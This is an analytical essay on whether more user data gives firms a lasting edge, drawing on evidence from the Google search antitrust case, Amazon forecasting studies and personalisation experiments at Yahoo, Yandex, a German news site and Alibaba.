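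The 93% figure is less informative than it looks because it mostly reflects how much bigger Google is than Bing. If people typed every phrase exactly once, the share that only Google saw would equal Google's share of the two engines' searches. On mobile devices, where Google had 94.9% of queries and Bing had 1.3%, that would be 98.6%. Whinston's figure for phones was 98.4%, according to part of the plaintiffs' trial filing, *Google's Contracts Harm Competition In The General Search Services Market*. Bing would also have seen more of the phrases over a longer period, and it can learn from differently worded queries that mean the same thing.

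The filing also reports the overlap by number of searches, which is more useful than counting distinct phrases. About half of all the searches that week were for phrases that only Google received. Phrases that both engines received tended to be common ones, so they make up a larger share of searches than of distinct phrases.

Estimates of the share of searches that are rare vary widely. The US District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025), in which Mehta set the remedies, cites a Google document in which rare queries make up about a third of search volume and 90% of distinct queries. It also cites a finding by Allcott and colleagues that at least 38.7% of Bing searches were for phrases with fewer than 100 searches in a year. In the Cliqz study, the figure was 74%.

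Those figures use different definitions, but they would differ even under a single definition, because queries that are rare on a small engine become common as it grows. A query that appears once a week in a small German panel may appear thousands of times a week at Google. The 74% is therefore a fair description of what a tiny entrant faces, but it is much less informative about Bing.

Counting queries by their wording can also understate how many are rare. Millions of people type "best restaurants near me", but the right answer depends on where they are. Mikhail Parakhin, who ran Bing, testified that even a small change of location can change the results dramatically, so this one popular phrase is in effect thousands of rare queries. The meaning of other phrases depends on the time of year. Someone who searches for "us open" probably means the golf tournament in June and the tennis tournament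 in September.

Clicks and queries also help a search engine decide which pages to index and how often to revisit them. The Cliqz experiment kept the index fixed, so it could not measure this effect. Klein and colleagues treat a good index as depending largely on money, but the US District Court for the District of Columbia relies on testimony from Google staff that query data matter too, especially for obscure pages. If so, the experiment misses part of the benefit of user data.

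Mehta did not accept that Google had reached the point where more data stop being useful. In the 2024 opinion he called that point "far from established", meaning that evidence for it was lacking, and added that data would keep some value beyond it. He quoted Douglas Oard, a computer scientist, who had testified that a small engine with more data would improve "at a faster and faster rate up to some point", which describes the steep part of an S-shaped curve. The Cliqz ratings don't clearly show such a curve, since each additional click seems to have been worth less than the one before, even for rare queries.

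In 2025 the judge considered the estimate by Allcott and colleagues and conceded that shared data might not help Bing much on desktop computers. He pointed out, though, that their study covered only desktop searches, and that Bing might gain more on mobile because its share there is so small. His argument is reasonable, but nobody seems to have measured the effect on mobile.

### Systems that memorise and systems that generalise

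The experiments so far hold the algorithm fixed. But how much data a search engine needs also depends on how it uses the data, and Google's methods have changed a great deal.

Eric Lehman, who worked on ranking at Google, described Navboost as "just a giant table" of queries, pages and clicks. It memorises past searches, so it can help the next person who types "tv picture looks weird", but it can't help someone who types "strange colours on my television" if nobody has typed that before.

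Other systems generalise to queries that nobody has typed before by learning from many examples how the wording of queries relates to the content of pages. Google's RankBrain and RankBERT work this way, as does a later system called RankEmbed, which turns each query and page into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. It can match "strange colours" to a page about a faulty picture even if the two have no words in common.

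Systems that generalise need far fewer examples than systems that memorise. The US District Court for the District of Columbia found in 2024 that Google's memorising systems learned from up to a trillion examples and its generalising systems from about a billion. Lehman testified that RankEmbed gives better results than earlier ranking models, even though Google trains it on a hundredth of the data.

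Bing needs 17.5 years to collect as many clicks as Navboost uses. If those earlier models used about as many, then by a rough calculation Bing could collect the hundredth needed for a model like RankEmbed in about two months, so the number of clicks should not prevent it from training one. An engine a thousandth of Google's size would still need almost 11 years.

RankEmbed also uses a different type of data. Google trains it on a sample from 70 days of search logs and on scores from people it pays to judge results. A rival can hire its own judges, though it can't buy Google's logs on the open market.

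Generalising systems also help most with rare queries, where small engines are weakest. Pandu Nayak, Google's vice president for search, testified that a later version of RankEmbed was particularly useful for these queries, because understanding language matters more when there are few clicks. The curves from Cliqz in 2020 and Bing in 2022 may therefore understate what a new engine could do today with the same amount of data.

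The best real example in the trial record is Neeva, a small search engine that former Google executives founded and then closed in 2023. The 2024 findings describe how it used AI to work with less user data, which shows that a newcomer could replace some clicks with better models. We don't know how many, because nobody ran the equivalent of the Cliqz experiment on Neeva, with and without its AI. Neeva's closure is weak evidence that its results were bad, since a search engine can fail for many other reasons.

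There are also good reasons to doubt that generalising has made clicks unimportant. Google built its early large language models, which learn to predict text, without any user data, but it kept using Navboost and its other click-based systems afterwards. It also kept storing huge amounts of user data because it considered them worth the expense. The data therefore have some value, though not necessarily much. Google earned more than $146 billion from search advertising in 2021, so even a tiny improvement in quality would pay for a lot of storage.

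Memorised clicks probably also contain information that a language model cannot infer on its own. If ten pages all explain how to fix a television, a model may rate all ten as relevant, but only users can reveal that eight are unreadable on a phone.

Better models also help the market leader. In 2021, Apple compared the relevance of results from Google and Bing and found Google ahead almost everywhere, with a particularly large lead on rare queries. By then, Google had been using systems that generalise across queries for years. Apple's comparison can't separate the effect of data from that of engineering, but it shows that these systems had not erased Google's lead on rare queries, where data are scarcest.

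### Chatbots and the obscure fact

Chatbots learn mostly from web pages and other text, but they too lack data on rare cases. Greg Durrett, a computer scientist who testified at the remedies hearing, explained that language models are reasonably accurate on facts that appear often in their training text but struggle with less familiar ones. The missing data are text, which more clicks would not supply.

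The usual remedy is grounding, in which the chatbot searches the web and bases its answer on the results. Its answers on obscure subjects then depend on how well the search engine handles rare queries. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, estimated that a bit more than half of what its users want relies on rare queries. OpenAI was building its own search index and aimed to answer 80% of queries with it. People in the industry call this an "80–20 problem" because the first 80% is expensive but achievable within a few years, while the last 20% requires an engine to cover very obscure pages.

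OpenAI stood to gain from access to Google's data, so Turley had a reason to stress how hard the last 20% is. But his account fits the Cliqz results, in which a small search engine did well except on rare queries.

In 2025 the US District Court for the District of Columbia found that Google's Gemini app had no distinct lead in factual accuracy or on other technical tests. Gemini should have been more accurate than other chatbots if clicks gave Google a large advantage in search and chatbots depend on search. The court also found that nobody had shown that Google's scale in search made its AI answers better. Durrett would say only that a better search index should logically lead to better answers.

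Google's own decisions support this. It considered using search data in the first and largest stage of training its Gemini models, but decided that the benefits did not justify the cost. Witnesses from Microsoft and OpenAI said that their companies did not use clicks and queries at this stage either. Google does use some search data later, to train the model that writes AI Overviews, but the plaintiffs did not establish what kind of data it used, how much, or whether the data made a difference.

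To ground its answers, Gemini uses FastSearch, a quick version of Google's search that relies on RankEmbed and retrieves fewer pages. The results are worse than those of the full search engine, but Google considers them good enough for grounding. A person searching the web may click only the first link, while a chatbot can read ten pages and ignore the bad ones, so the order of the pages may matter less for a chatbot. Retrieving the right page among the ten matters just as much, and it is the hard part of search when the question is obscure.

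The accuracy tests may have included few obscure questions, which are the ones where Google's data should help. The hearing also took place in spring 2025, and both the models and the way they search have changed a lot since. Still, the US government had a strong incentive to show that Google's search data gave it an edge in AI, and it could not do so even with access to Google's internal documents.

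## Retail demand forecasting at Amazon

Retail forecasts are much easier to grade than search results. A shop predicts how many units of a product it will sell next week, and a week later it can compare that forecast with actual sales. The search studies had to rely on clicks or paid raters because nobody can say exactly how good a page of search results is.

Bajari, Chernozhukov and colleagues (2018), in *The Impact of Big Data on Firm Performance*, tested whether more data made Amazon's forecasts more accurate. Amazon predicts demand for each product for the current week and up to 52 weeks ahead, and its software uses the predictions to order stock. If a forecast is too high, Amazon has to mark down the excess stock, and if it is too low, Amazon runs out and disappointed customers may shop elsewhere next time. Better forecasts could therefore bring in more customers and more sales data,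 which would be a data network effect.

All four authors had ties to Amazon. Bajari was its chief economist, Suzuki worked there, and Chernozhukov and Hortaçsu did the research as contractors. They used Amazon's proprietary data, which outsiders cannot check. The replication deposit by Bajari and colleagues (2019) contains only a 14.6-kilobyte text file, which is too small to hold the sales records.

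The study measures forecast error as the gap between forecast and actual sales, divided by actual sales plus one. If Amazon forecasts 12 units and sells 9, the error is 3/10, or 30%. Adding one avoids dividing by zero, which matters because roughly 70 to 80% of the electronics products in the sample sold nothing in a typical week. The study counts the largest 30% of errors across all forecasts as big errors, and its main results show how the chance of a big error changes with the amount of data.

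### More products or more weeks

Amazon's sales data can grow when the company adds products to a category such as headphones, which raises *N*, the number of products, or when it collects more weeks of history on each product, which raises *T*, the number of weeks.

To work out what each should be worth, Bajari and colleagues use a factor model, in which products share common movements:

log((*Q* + 1)/*V*) = *αF* + *βX* + *ε*

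Here *Q* is the number of units sold and *V* is the product's general sales level. *F* is a sales pattern that many products share, such as the Christmas rush, and *α* is how strongly this product responds to it. *X* covers known features such as price, *β* is their effect, and *ε* is random variation.

Amazon can estimate the size of this week's Christmas rush by averaging over many products, so the error in *F* shrinks at the square-root rate, 1/√*N*. But a million other products cannot reveal how strongly one pair of headphones responds to Christmas. Amazon has to watch that pair over many weeks, so the error in *α* shrinks at 1/√*T*. A forecast needs both numbers. The online appendix by Bajari and colleagues gives the result as a limit on the chance of a big error:

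Chance of a big error ≤ *Λ* + *C*(1/√*N* + 1/√*T*)

*Λ* is the part that no amount of data can remove, and *C* is a constant. The next table shows the part in brackets.

| Products (*N*) | Weeks (*T*) | 1/√*N* | 1/√*T* | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 25 | 0.100 | 0.200 | 0.300 |
| 10,000 | 25 | 0.010 | 0.200 | 0.210 |
| 1,000,000 | 25 | 0.001 | 0.200 | 0.201 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 0.010 | 0.100 | 0.110 |

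Increasing the number of products from 10,000 to a million barely changes the total forecast error, because nearly all the remaining error comes from the short history. Quadrupling the length of the history almost halves the total error.

In the electronics data, the average forecast had about 8,100 products in its category and 128 weeks of history. Doubling the number of products would cut the sum by 3%, while doubling the history would cut it by 26%. So the theory already predicts that extra products help a retailer of Amazon's size very little. It predicts a much larger benefit for a small shop with 100 products and the same 128 weeks of history, whose sum is nearly twice Amazon's.

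### What the regressions found

The electronics sample covers 6,079 products from December 2012 to June 2017 and includes about 497,000 weekly forecasts. The regressions give each product its own baseline, as the Bing study did for queries. They also group histories and categories by size instead of assuming the square-root law.

Forecasts could improve over the years for reasons unrelated to the amount of data, so the researchers ran three versions of each regression, one with no control for the date, one with a smooth trend, and one with a separate control for every week. The table gives the change in the chance of a big error, in percentage points, compared with products with at most 20 weeks of history.

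| Weeks of history | No date control | Smooth trend | Control for every week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21–58 | −5.9 | −2.4 | −1.7 |
| 59–99 | −9.8 | −1.8 | −1.9 |
| 100–148 | −16.7 | −3.3 | −3.1 |
| 149–199 | −26.5 | −7.1 | −4.7 |
| 200–278 | −34.2 | −7.6 | −4.7 |

A longer history goes with better forecasts in every column, but the size of the gain depends heavily on the date control. Bajari and colleagues think the true effect lies between the extremes, which are 5 and 34 points for the oldest products.

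They describe the returns to history as diminishing but acknowledge an exception in the column without a date control, where the pattern is hard to see. Under the square-root law, going from 40 weeks to 80 should help about four times as much as going from 174 to 239. In that column's estimates for the corresponding groups, it helps about half as much. In the last column, the gains level off after about 150 weeks.

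Having more products in a category did not improve forecasts. With a control for each week, forecasts were 1.4 to 7.5 points worse in categories of more than 200 products than in smaller ones, though none of these differences is statistically significant at the 5% level. With the smooth trend instead, forecasts in the largest categories were 13.4 points worse, a statistically significant difference.

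Bajari and colleagues (2019) call the effect of *N* "essentially flat", but their estimates are too imprecise to show that it is zero. Most have a margin of error of 7 or 8 points either way, so for most category sizes the data are compatible with a 5-point benefit from more products, which is as large as the benefit of a long history in the same regression.

The researchers repeated the analysis for all 36 of Amazon's major product groups. Clothing, shoes, kitchen goods and PCs were exceptions to the flat result: the chance of a big error fell by 30 to 50 percentage points as the category grew from very small, then stayed level. In the home group, it rose. For about 90% of the other groups, the effect was within roughly 15 points in either direction. A 15-point change is half the average chance of a big error, which is 30%. The results therefore look more like a mixture of gains and losses,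 with no consistent benefit, than a uniform zero.

Accuracy also improved over time, regardless of the amount of data. In the smooth-trend regression for electronics, the chance of a big error fell by about 32 percentage points over the four and a half years, roughly four times the effect of the longest histories.

### Separating history from everything else

The date control matters so much because a product gains exactly one week of history every week. If each extra week of history cut the chance of a big error by a tenth of a percentage point, for every product and without limit, then every existing product would improve by that amount each week. A control for every week would absorb the whole gain, so history would appear useless even though it caused all the improvement.

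The scatter plot in Bajari and colleagues' paper suggests that controlling for both product and week leaves too little variation in age to estimate the effect, although they say that a small but sufficient amount remains. The variation left in the plot is about a hundred-millionth of a week, which is rounding error. The estimates in the last column therefore depend on the assumption that history helps only when a product crosses from one age group into the next, for instance at 58 weeks, and they cannot show a steady benefit from each additional week.

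Products also change as they age. Sales of a new phone case may fluctuate after its launch and settle down a year later, which would make them easier to forecast even if Amazon deleted the first year's records. Products that sell tend to stay in the catalogue, and in many of Amazon's product lines, half or more of the products enter or leave within a year. The surviving products may therefore always have been easier to forecast. The product baselines remove that problem, but they can't separate the effect of a longer sales history from the effect of a product's maturity.

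The researchers checked whether products that hardly sell explained the result. They split electronics by sales in the first half of the period and examined the second half. Without a date control, a long history was associated with fewer big errors, by 31 points among products that sold well and 18 points among products that hardly sold. With a control for every week, these differences shrank to about 7 and 4 points, and neither was statistically significant.

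A cleaner test would be to forecast demand for the same product in the same week several times, hiding more of the product's history each time. Amazon could easily run this test, but the study doesn't include it.

### Better models and pooled data

Bajari and colleagues attribute most of the improvement over time to better models and technology. The improvement remains after they account for *N* and *T*, and during that time Amazon's forecasting team was testing new models, adding inputs such as traffic data and getting faster computers. Their explanation is plausible, but the regressions don't include a measure of technology, so the trend includes anything else that changed. One large drop in average error came from the sudden addition of many new products to the forecasts, though the product baselines should remove most of that effect.

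Amazon Science's *The history of Amazon's forecasting algorithm* supports their explanation. In 2008 the company used textbook methods, with separate add-ons for problems such as seasonal products. Amazon scientist Kari Torkkola replaced much of this with a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees. In the summers of 2014 and 2015 his team tried neural networks, which did no better. The networks did better only when the team trained them on the same measure of error it used to judge forecasts. Amazon claims a 15-fold gain in accuracy but does not explain how it measured this.

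But the same history also complicates the finding on *N*. Torkkola trained his random forest on products from many categories at once, and says that this "gained statistical strength across multiple categories". The model can forecast demand for a new video game using the launches of similar-behaving products in any category. A model like this improves forecasts in every category from the day Amazon starts using it, so the gain would appear in the regressions as progress over time. A flat effect of *N* within categories therefore doesn't rule out a benefit from pooling data across them.

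The amount of data may also have made the better models possible. *Criteria for Classifying Forecasting Methods* (2022) explains that one product's history is only enough to fit a small model reliably, while a neural network with millions of parameters needs a large collection of related histories. The products don't have to be similar. Montero-Manso and Hyndman (2020), in *Principles and Algorithms for Forecasting Groups of Time Series*, show that one model for a whole collection is as general as a separate model for each product, and can safely be more complex.

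Pooled models have done very well in forecasting contests since the Amazon study. *Ensembles of Localised Models for Time Series Forecasting* (2020) reports that they won M5, a contest to predict Walmart's sales, and all the recent contests on Kaggle, a competition website. These wins show that pooling works, but they don't show how much data it needs.

Kunz, Birr and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Learning based Forecasting*, come closest to measuring that. At Zalando, a European fashion retailer, they trained the same neural network on histories from different numbers of products, keeping training time comparable and always testing on the same 760,000 or so products. For two of the three starting dates, each tenfold increase in training products cut the error by a roughly similar percentage.

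This is better evidence on *N* than Amazon's regressions, because Kunz and colleagues deliberately varied the amount of data. But it probably overstates a small retailer's disadvantage. The networks trained on few products still had to forecast the entire catalogue, including many items absent from their training, while a small shop would only need to forecast the products it sells. The network needed training data on between 0.2% and 6.6% of the products, or roughly 1,500 to 50,000, to forecast better than repeating last week's sales.

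*N* matters most for products with little history of their own. In *When Does Pooling Pay?*, Bai and Chu (2025) forecast each product by mixing its own record with the average for its group. To estimate the chance that a product sells at all in a given period, they gave its own record a weight of *n*/(*n* + *φ*), where *n* is the number of past periods and *φ* is larger when the products resemble each other. They then hid older records while keeping the test period the same. On two monthly datasets of products that rarely sell, using data from other products improved forecasts by 5% and 12% when each product had six months of history, but by only about 1% with full histories. On the Walmart data, it did not improve forecasts, even with 28 days of history.

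However, a pooled neural network beat Bai and Chu's method on the Walmart data by at least 9%. They attribute this to changes over time and calendar patterns, which their method ignores. Pooling can therefore help in ways that using a group average does not.

Damato, Rubattu and colleagues (2026), in *Intermittent time series forecasting*, compared forecasting methods on more than 40,000 sales histories. A small neural network trained on many products together consistently beat models fitted to each product separately. Larger networks were slower and less accurate.

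The largest retailers still report big improvements, but they add several things at once. Han, Shi and colleagues (2026) report in *TimeHF 2.0* that a new pooled model at the Chinese retailer JD.com was 18 to 19% more accurate than the company's original neural network. The new model also uses regional sales, weather forecasts and written plans from staff. Amazon says that its latest model contributed to a 20% improvement in regional forecasts, and stresses the addition of weather and holiday data, which any retailer can get.

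Small retailers may not need many sales records of their own to benefit from pooling, because they can use a model that someone else has already trained. *TopoPrimer* (2026) compares such models with networks trained on a company's own data. During peak demand, the ready-made model Chronos had an average error of 1.85 units in the first week, compared with 2.02 for a standard network trained on the company's data. By the fourth week, Chronos had the higher error, at 2.78 compared with 2.25. An improved version of the company's network had a lower error than Chronos in all four weeks, so the company's data still had some value.

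The later evidence therefore limits the finding on *N* but does not overturn it. Adding more headphones to a catalogue that already has thousands probably does little to improve the forecasts. But data on other products help to forecast sales of new or rarely sold items and to train complex models, and Zalando's results suggest these gains can continue well beyond a few thousand products.

### More customers

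A data network effect depends on the number of customers, which none of these studies varies. In the factor model, more customers raise *V*, the general sales level, which cancels out of the percentage error. Bajari and colleagues conclude that selling more of each product does not make forecasts more accurate in percentage terms. But they assume that the retailer already knows *V*, and a small shop has to estimate it from a handful of sales.

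Suppose customers buy independently and demand is steady. One shop sells an average of 4 pairs of headphones a week and another sells 400. After one week, the large shop can estimate its average to within about 5%, while the small shop needs 100 weeks to do as well. Even if both shops knew their averages exactly and had nothing left to learn, the large shop could forecast its weekly sales more accurately, because they typically vary by about 5%, compared with about 50% at the small shop.

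Winning more customers increases a retailer's sales in each week but doesn't lengthen its sales history. A shop that has sold the same headphones for three years has data from three Christmases, whether it sold 600 pairs or 60,000. The benefit of a longer history therefore goes to the retailer that started selling the product first, rather than the one with the most customers.

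## Data on individual users and personalisation

A firm's record of one customer grows the longer that customer stays, regardless of how many other customers the firm has. Such records can still contribute to a data network effect if the firm's software uses them to serve other customers better.

### Learning from one history and from many

Yoganarasimhan (2020), in *Search Personalization Using Machine Learning*, gives the example of the query "java", which can mean coffee, a programming language or an island. If a user clicked a guide to the island the last time she searched for "java", the search engine can put that guide first the next time. This within-user learning needs no data on anyone else.

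If Chloe has never searched for "java", the engine can use collaborative filtering, which predicts what one person will like from the choices of people with similar histories. Suppose it has these records:

| Person | Past clicks on software pages | Past clicks on travel pages | Choice for "java" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 8 | 0 | Programming tutorial |
| Ben | 1 | 6 | Island guide |
| Chloe | 1 | 3 | Unknown |

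The cosine is a common measure of similarity. The software multiplies two people's counts for each kind of page, adds up the results, and divides by the size of each history (the square root of the sum of its squared counts). The result is 1 for people who divide their clicks in the same proportions and 0 for people with nothing in common. It is (1 × 1 + 3 × 6) / (√10 × √37), or 0.99, for Chloe and Ben, and 0.32 for Chloe and Anna. Because Chloe is more similar to Ben, the engine shows her the island guide.

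Chloe benefits from Ben's history as well as her own. If the engine had kept his click on the guide but deleted his earlier clicks, it would have no evidence that he likes travel and couldn't use his choice to predict hers. Collaborative filtering is therefore a form of across-user learning, even though it uses personal records.

Search histories also raise the limit on how well an engine can perform. Suppose 60% of the people who search for "java" want the language and 40% want the island. An engine without histories does best by showing everyone a programming tutorial first, which satisfies 60% of them. A billion more clicks wouldn't raise that figure. An engine that could use histories to tell programmers from travellers might satisfy nearly everyone.

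### When one kind of data raises the value of another

Clicks on a query's results and the histories of the people who search for it may therefore be complements, meaning that each makes the other more useful. Schaefer and Sapi (2019), in *Data Network Effects*, looked for this in Yahoo's logs from 1 July to 1 August 2010. The logs cover about 80 million searches by 29 million users for 67,000 different queries.

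A search counted as a success if the user's last click was on the top link. It counted as a failure if the user tried the top link, came back and settled on the fourth, but still as a success if the user read the top page and gave up. Grades from human experts gave similar results.

For each query, the researchers calculated the average number of searches the log held for each person who typed it. They compared queries at the upper quartile (4.78 searches per person) with queries at the lower quartile (2.79). These numbers are low because the log is only a sample of Yahoo's traffic.

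Results improved faster when Yahoo knew more about the searchers. Among queries that started the month with a success rate of 25% and received 10,000 searches, the rate rose by about 8 percentage points when searchers had long histories and 4.8 points when they had short ones. Queries from searchers with long histories also had higher success rates overall, by roughly 8 to 18 points, and the gap tended to widen as searches accumulated.

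Schaefer and Sapi describe the process with this equation:

*Q* = 1 − (1 − *μ*) / *S*^*δ*(*H*)

*Q* is the quality of the results, *S* is the number of past searches for the query, and *μ* reflects how easy the query is. *H* is the average length of the searchers' histories, and *δ* sets the speed of learning. If histories help, *δ* rises with *H*.

If *δ* is 0.1, for example, halving the remaining shortfall in quality requires 2¹⁰, or 1,024, times as many searches. If longer histories raise *δ* to 0.2, it requires only 2⁵, or 32, times as many. Returns diminish in both cases, but the engine with longer histories needs a much smaller increase in searches for the same proportional improvement.

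*Complementarities in learning from data* (2023) argues that data can have diminishing returns in each task and still favour the firm that has more, because one kind of data can make another more valuable. As an invented example, suppose the gain in quality were *S*^0.6 × *H*^0.6, where *S* and *H* are the amounts of two kinds of data. Doubling either alone would raise the gain by 52%, so each has diminishing returns, but doubling both would raise it by 130%. Most studies vary one kind of data and hold the rest fixed. According to the paper, ignoring this complementarity could lead people to underestimate the advantages of scale. The Yahoo results show that one kind of data may raise the value of the other, but not that the combined returns are as strong as in this example.

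The argument also does not by itself favour the larger firm. *H* is the average history per person, so an engine that doubles its users without changing their habits has the same *H* as before. An earlier version, *Learning from Data and Network Effects* (2020), compares two equally efficient engines with the same number of users, and concludes that the one with longer histories may improve faster. An engine could have longer histories because it is older, because its users rarely go elsewhere, or because it combines records across services such as maps and video. Large firms often have all three advantages, but merging two databases that cover the same people could lengthen histories without adding users.

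### How far to trust the Yahoo result

The main worry is that queries from users with long histories may be easier to answer than other queries. For example, people who type "facebook" every morning build up long histories, but the search engine can rank Facebook first without using any data about them.

Schaefer and Sapi prove that, in their model, a fixed difference in query difficulty could not explain why the gap widens. Every query approaches the same maximum quality, so an initial difference would shrink as searches accumulated. Easier queries could explain the pattern only if the difference in difficulty also grew with popularity. They consider this condition restrictive, but it is plausible because the most popular queries include many website names, which habitual users type repeatedly.

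Following queries over the month doesn't remove the problem. The researchers acknowledge that differences in difficulty could also make results for queries with long histories appear to improve faster. If two queries have the same success rate now, the easier one probably reached it with fewer searches, so its success rate is still rising faster with each additional search.

One check does support their explanation. They had no data on searches before July 2010, so they used each query's traffic that month to estimate its earlier traffic. When they dropped queries whose traffic fluctuated, for which this estimate is less reliable, the gap between long and short histories grew. Better measurement should make the gap clearer if their explanation is right, but it should also do so if the gap reflects a real difference in difficulty.

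The data are also 16 years old. Search engines have since added models that generalise from the wording of queries, which may need fewer clicks and user histories to predict what people want. But they could also get more out of a long history than Yahoo's software did, so the effect may now be smaller or larger than it was in these data.

### How fast the returns to a history fall

The Yahoo study compares long histories with short ones but doesn't measure what each additional search by the same person adds. Yoganarasimhan comes closer to doing so, using data on 65 million searches by 5.7 million users over 27 days in 2011 on Yandex, the leading Russian search engine.

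She built a model that reorders the ten links on the first page of results. It uses 293 pieces of information, such as how often all users click a link and how often the current user does. To grade the model, she counted how many places each clicked link was from its position in a perfect ordering. If the best link is third, for example, the error is two places.

Personalised ranking reduced the average error by 9.43% compared with Yandex's own ranking and raised predicted clicks on the top link by 3.5%. Users with longer search histories benefited more.

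| Past searches by the user | Reduction in ranking error |
|---|---|
| At most 10 | 6.7% |
| At most 50 | Nearly 8% |
| Any number | 9.4% |
| At least 50 | More than 11% |
| At least 100 | Nearly 12.5% |

The returns to a user's search history diminish, but a rough calculation suggests they do so more slowly than the table implies. In the table, people with at most ten searches get more than half the improvement of people with at least a hundred, but part of that improvement doesn't depend on the user's own past. When Yoganarasimhan removed the user-specific information, the model kept 47% of its gain on a related measure of quality. If that remaining gain is worth the same to everybody, it accounts for about 4.4 points in every row of the table. Personal history then adds about 2.3 points for people with at most ten searches and 8 points for people with at least a hundred, so at least ten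 times as much history brings about three and a half times the benefit.

The rows also contain different people, and heavy users may have more regular habits, which would make them easier to predict from the same number of searches. Hiding part of each person's history would have separated the effect of having more data from the effect of having more regular habits.

The gains also depended on the query. Personalisation reduced the error by more than 18% for queries on which people had clicked at least ten different pages, compared with more than 14% for all queries with at least one earlier click. Yoganarasimhan infers that personalisation helps least when people are using the search engine to reach a particular website. She predicted all these figures from past clicks and did not show the new rankings to anyone. She notes that people might click less if personalised results made them uneasy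 about their privacy.

*The Editor and the Algorithm* (Claussen, Peukert and Sen, 2021; later version published as Peukert, Sen and Claussen, 2024) tested personalisation on real users of a large German news site from December 2017 to May 2018. On each visit, the fourth article on the home page was randomly either a human editor's choice for all readers or an algorithm's choice for that reader from the roughly 80 articles on the page. The algorithm relied on what other people were reading until it had enough data on the reader's own clicks.

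In a simple comparison of averages, the algorithm got 1.1% fewer clicks than the editor. When the researchers compared visits by the same person, it got about 4% more. The two results differ largely because the site has many occasional readers about whom the algorithm knew little.

The editor outperformed the algorithm for readers with up to three past visits. The algorithm began to do better at around five visits, and by 50 it got 18.5% more clicks than the editor. After that its advantage barely changed, even though 1% of visits came from readers with more than 1,189 past visits. Comparing each reader with themselves controls for differences in how much people click, but not in how predictable they are, so regular readers' habits may also explain part of the algorithm's improvement.

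A programming error provided another test. For six days in January 2018, the software looked for data from the wrong year and stopped loading readers' new clicks. During those days the algorithm got 11% fewer clicks than the editor, although the drop was smaller for readers with more earlier visits. This is a surprisingly large drop for data less than a week out of date, and the error may have done other damage. If it didn't, a reader's recent clicks matter a great deal, and the total number of visits is a poor measure of how much useful information the site has about that reader.

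Claussen and colleagues estimate that automating the whole home page would bring in only about $18,000 a month in extra advertising revenue, compared with $7,200 for the data scientist to run it. A site with fewer than 47.5 million clicks a month would lose money by automating, so big sites benefit from spreading the fixed cost over more clicks rather than from having more data. Sen told the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy that data could give a news organisation some strategic advantage but did not look like a way to dominate the market.

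### Whose data help a newcomer

The news experiment also tested for a data network effect among readers. If other people's clicks improve the algorithm, it should do better after a busy day, when it has more clicks to learn from. Daily visitors ranged from about 430,000 to 750,000. Claussen and colleagues looked at readers on their first six visits, when the algorithm still relied heavily on other people's clicks.

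After busier days, new readers with mainstream tastes clicked the algorithm's choices more often, but new readers with unusual tastes did not. The researchers measured how unusual a reader's tastes were by the cosine distance between that reader's clicks and everyone else's. They call the result a "local data network effect" because more users improve the product only for people who resemble them.

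The evidence that a larger user base benefits mainstream readers is weaker than the evidence on personal histories, because the researchers did not control how many people visited. Traffic rises when there is big news, and the next day mainstream readers may all want the same story and so be easy to please. Claussen and colleagues estimate a gain of 6.6% for these readers for each 1% increase in the user base, but that rate could not hold over any large increase.

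Still, it makes sense that data from similar users is more useful for personalisation, and this qualifies the usual argument that more users bring more data, which improves the product and attracts more users. A service with ten million football fans has little data that would help it serve its first opera lover, so a smaller rival whose users are mostly opera lovers could serve her better.

### Removing personal data altogether

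The largest effect comes from an experiment in China on 555,800 Alibaba customers. *The Value of Personal Data in Internet Commerce* (Sun, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) describes how the researchers, three of the five from Alibaba, stopped the home page from using personal data to recommend products to a randomly chosen group of the customers.

*How Recommendation Affects Customer Search* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2023) gives more detail on the same experiment, which took place on an ordinary day in summer 2019. For the control group, the software could use each customer's demographics and past browsing, clicks and purchases. For the other group, it could use only data about products and sellers, so it recommended whatever was popular. The click-through rate on recommendations was 1.1% in that group, compared with 4.5% in the control group, and sales from recommendations were 81% lower.

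According to CKGSB (2024), Sun's business school in Beijing, the number of different products on the home page dropped from 4 million to about 280,000. Small and medium-sized sellers lost 90% of their home-page sales, and leading sellers lost 79%. Personal data were most useful for selling products that few people want, much as click data were most useful for rare queries.

The 81% figure covers only one part of the shop, so it overstates how much the shop as a whole depends on the data. Customers who saw poor recommendations used the search box more, and it worked as well as before. Yuan and colleagues report that extra purchases through search made up for 52.8% of the lost sales and raised search sales by 6.4%. These two figures make it possible to estimate the overall effect.

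| Average sales per customer (study's units) | With personal data | Without | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home-page recommendations | 1.36 | 0.26 | −81% |
| Search (estimated) | 9.1 | 9.7 | +6.4% |
| Both | 10.5 | 10.0 | −5% |

A 5% loss of sales is serious for a retailer, but it is far less than 81%. The loss might be larger if poor recommendations continued for months and customers began to leave, but a one-day experiment cannot measure that effect.

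The experiment also cannot show how quickly the benefit of additional history declines, because it compares full histories with none. USC Marshall, where Sun was also a professor, reported in 2023 that browsing and purchases fell most among customers who were newer to the site. This might mean that even a short history is very useful, or that newcomers were worse at finding products on their own. The second explanation fits Yuan and colleagues' finding that experienced customers adapted better to bad recommendations.

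As in the Cliqz experiment, removing data from software designed to use it probably overstates the disadvantage a rival would face. Any real competitor also starts collecting user histories from its first day.

### A better product or a better fit

Personal data can give a firm two advantages, which affect competition differently. The firm can use the data, through collaborative filtering, to improve the product for everyone, including people who have never used it. It can also tailor the product to existing users, which creates a switching cost because they would lose that personalisation by leaving.

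Suppose a search engine's general quality is 70 points, and a regular user's history adds another 5 for that user. A rival with better technology offers everyone 73 points. The regular user stays, because 75 is more than 73, while a newcomer with no history at either engine chooses the rival. The older engine keeps its regular user despite having worse technology, but that user's history doesn't make it more attractive to anyone else. The same would apply to an AI assistant that remembers a user's earlier conversations.

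This kind of switching cost therefore protects a firm more in a mature market, where nearly everyone already has a provider, than in a young one, where most customers have not yet built up a history with any provider.

How long a user is worse off after switching depends on how quickly the new provider can learn their preferences. If additional history quickly becomes less useful, as it seemed to on the news site, someone who switches regains most of the benefit after a few dozen visits. On Yandex, the median user in the last two days of the data had made 16 searches in less than 26 days. At that rate, it would take nearly three months to build up 50 searches at a new engine, though the results would improve during that time. Users would have a much stronger reason to stay if their history took years to rebuild.

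People can also avoid losing personalisation when they switch by using both services until the new one has caught up. None of these studies measured whether users with longer histories were less likely to leave, so any estimate of how much this loss deters switching is a guess based on the quality of the results.

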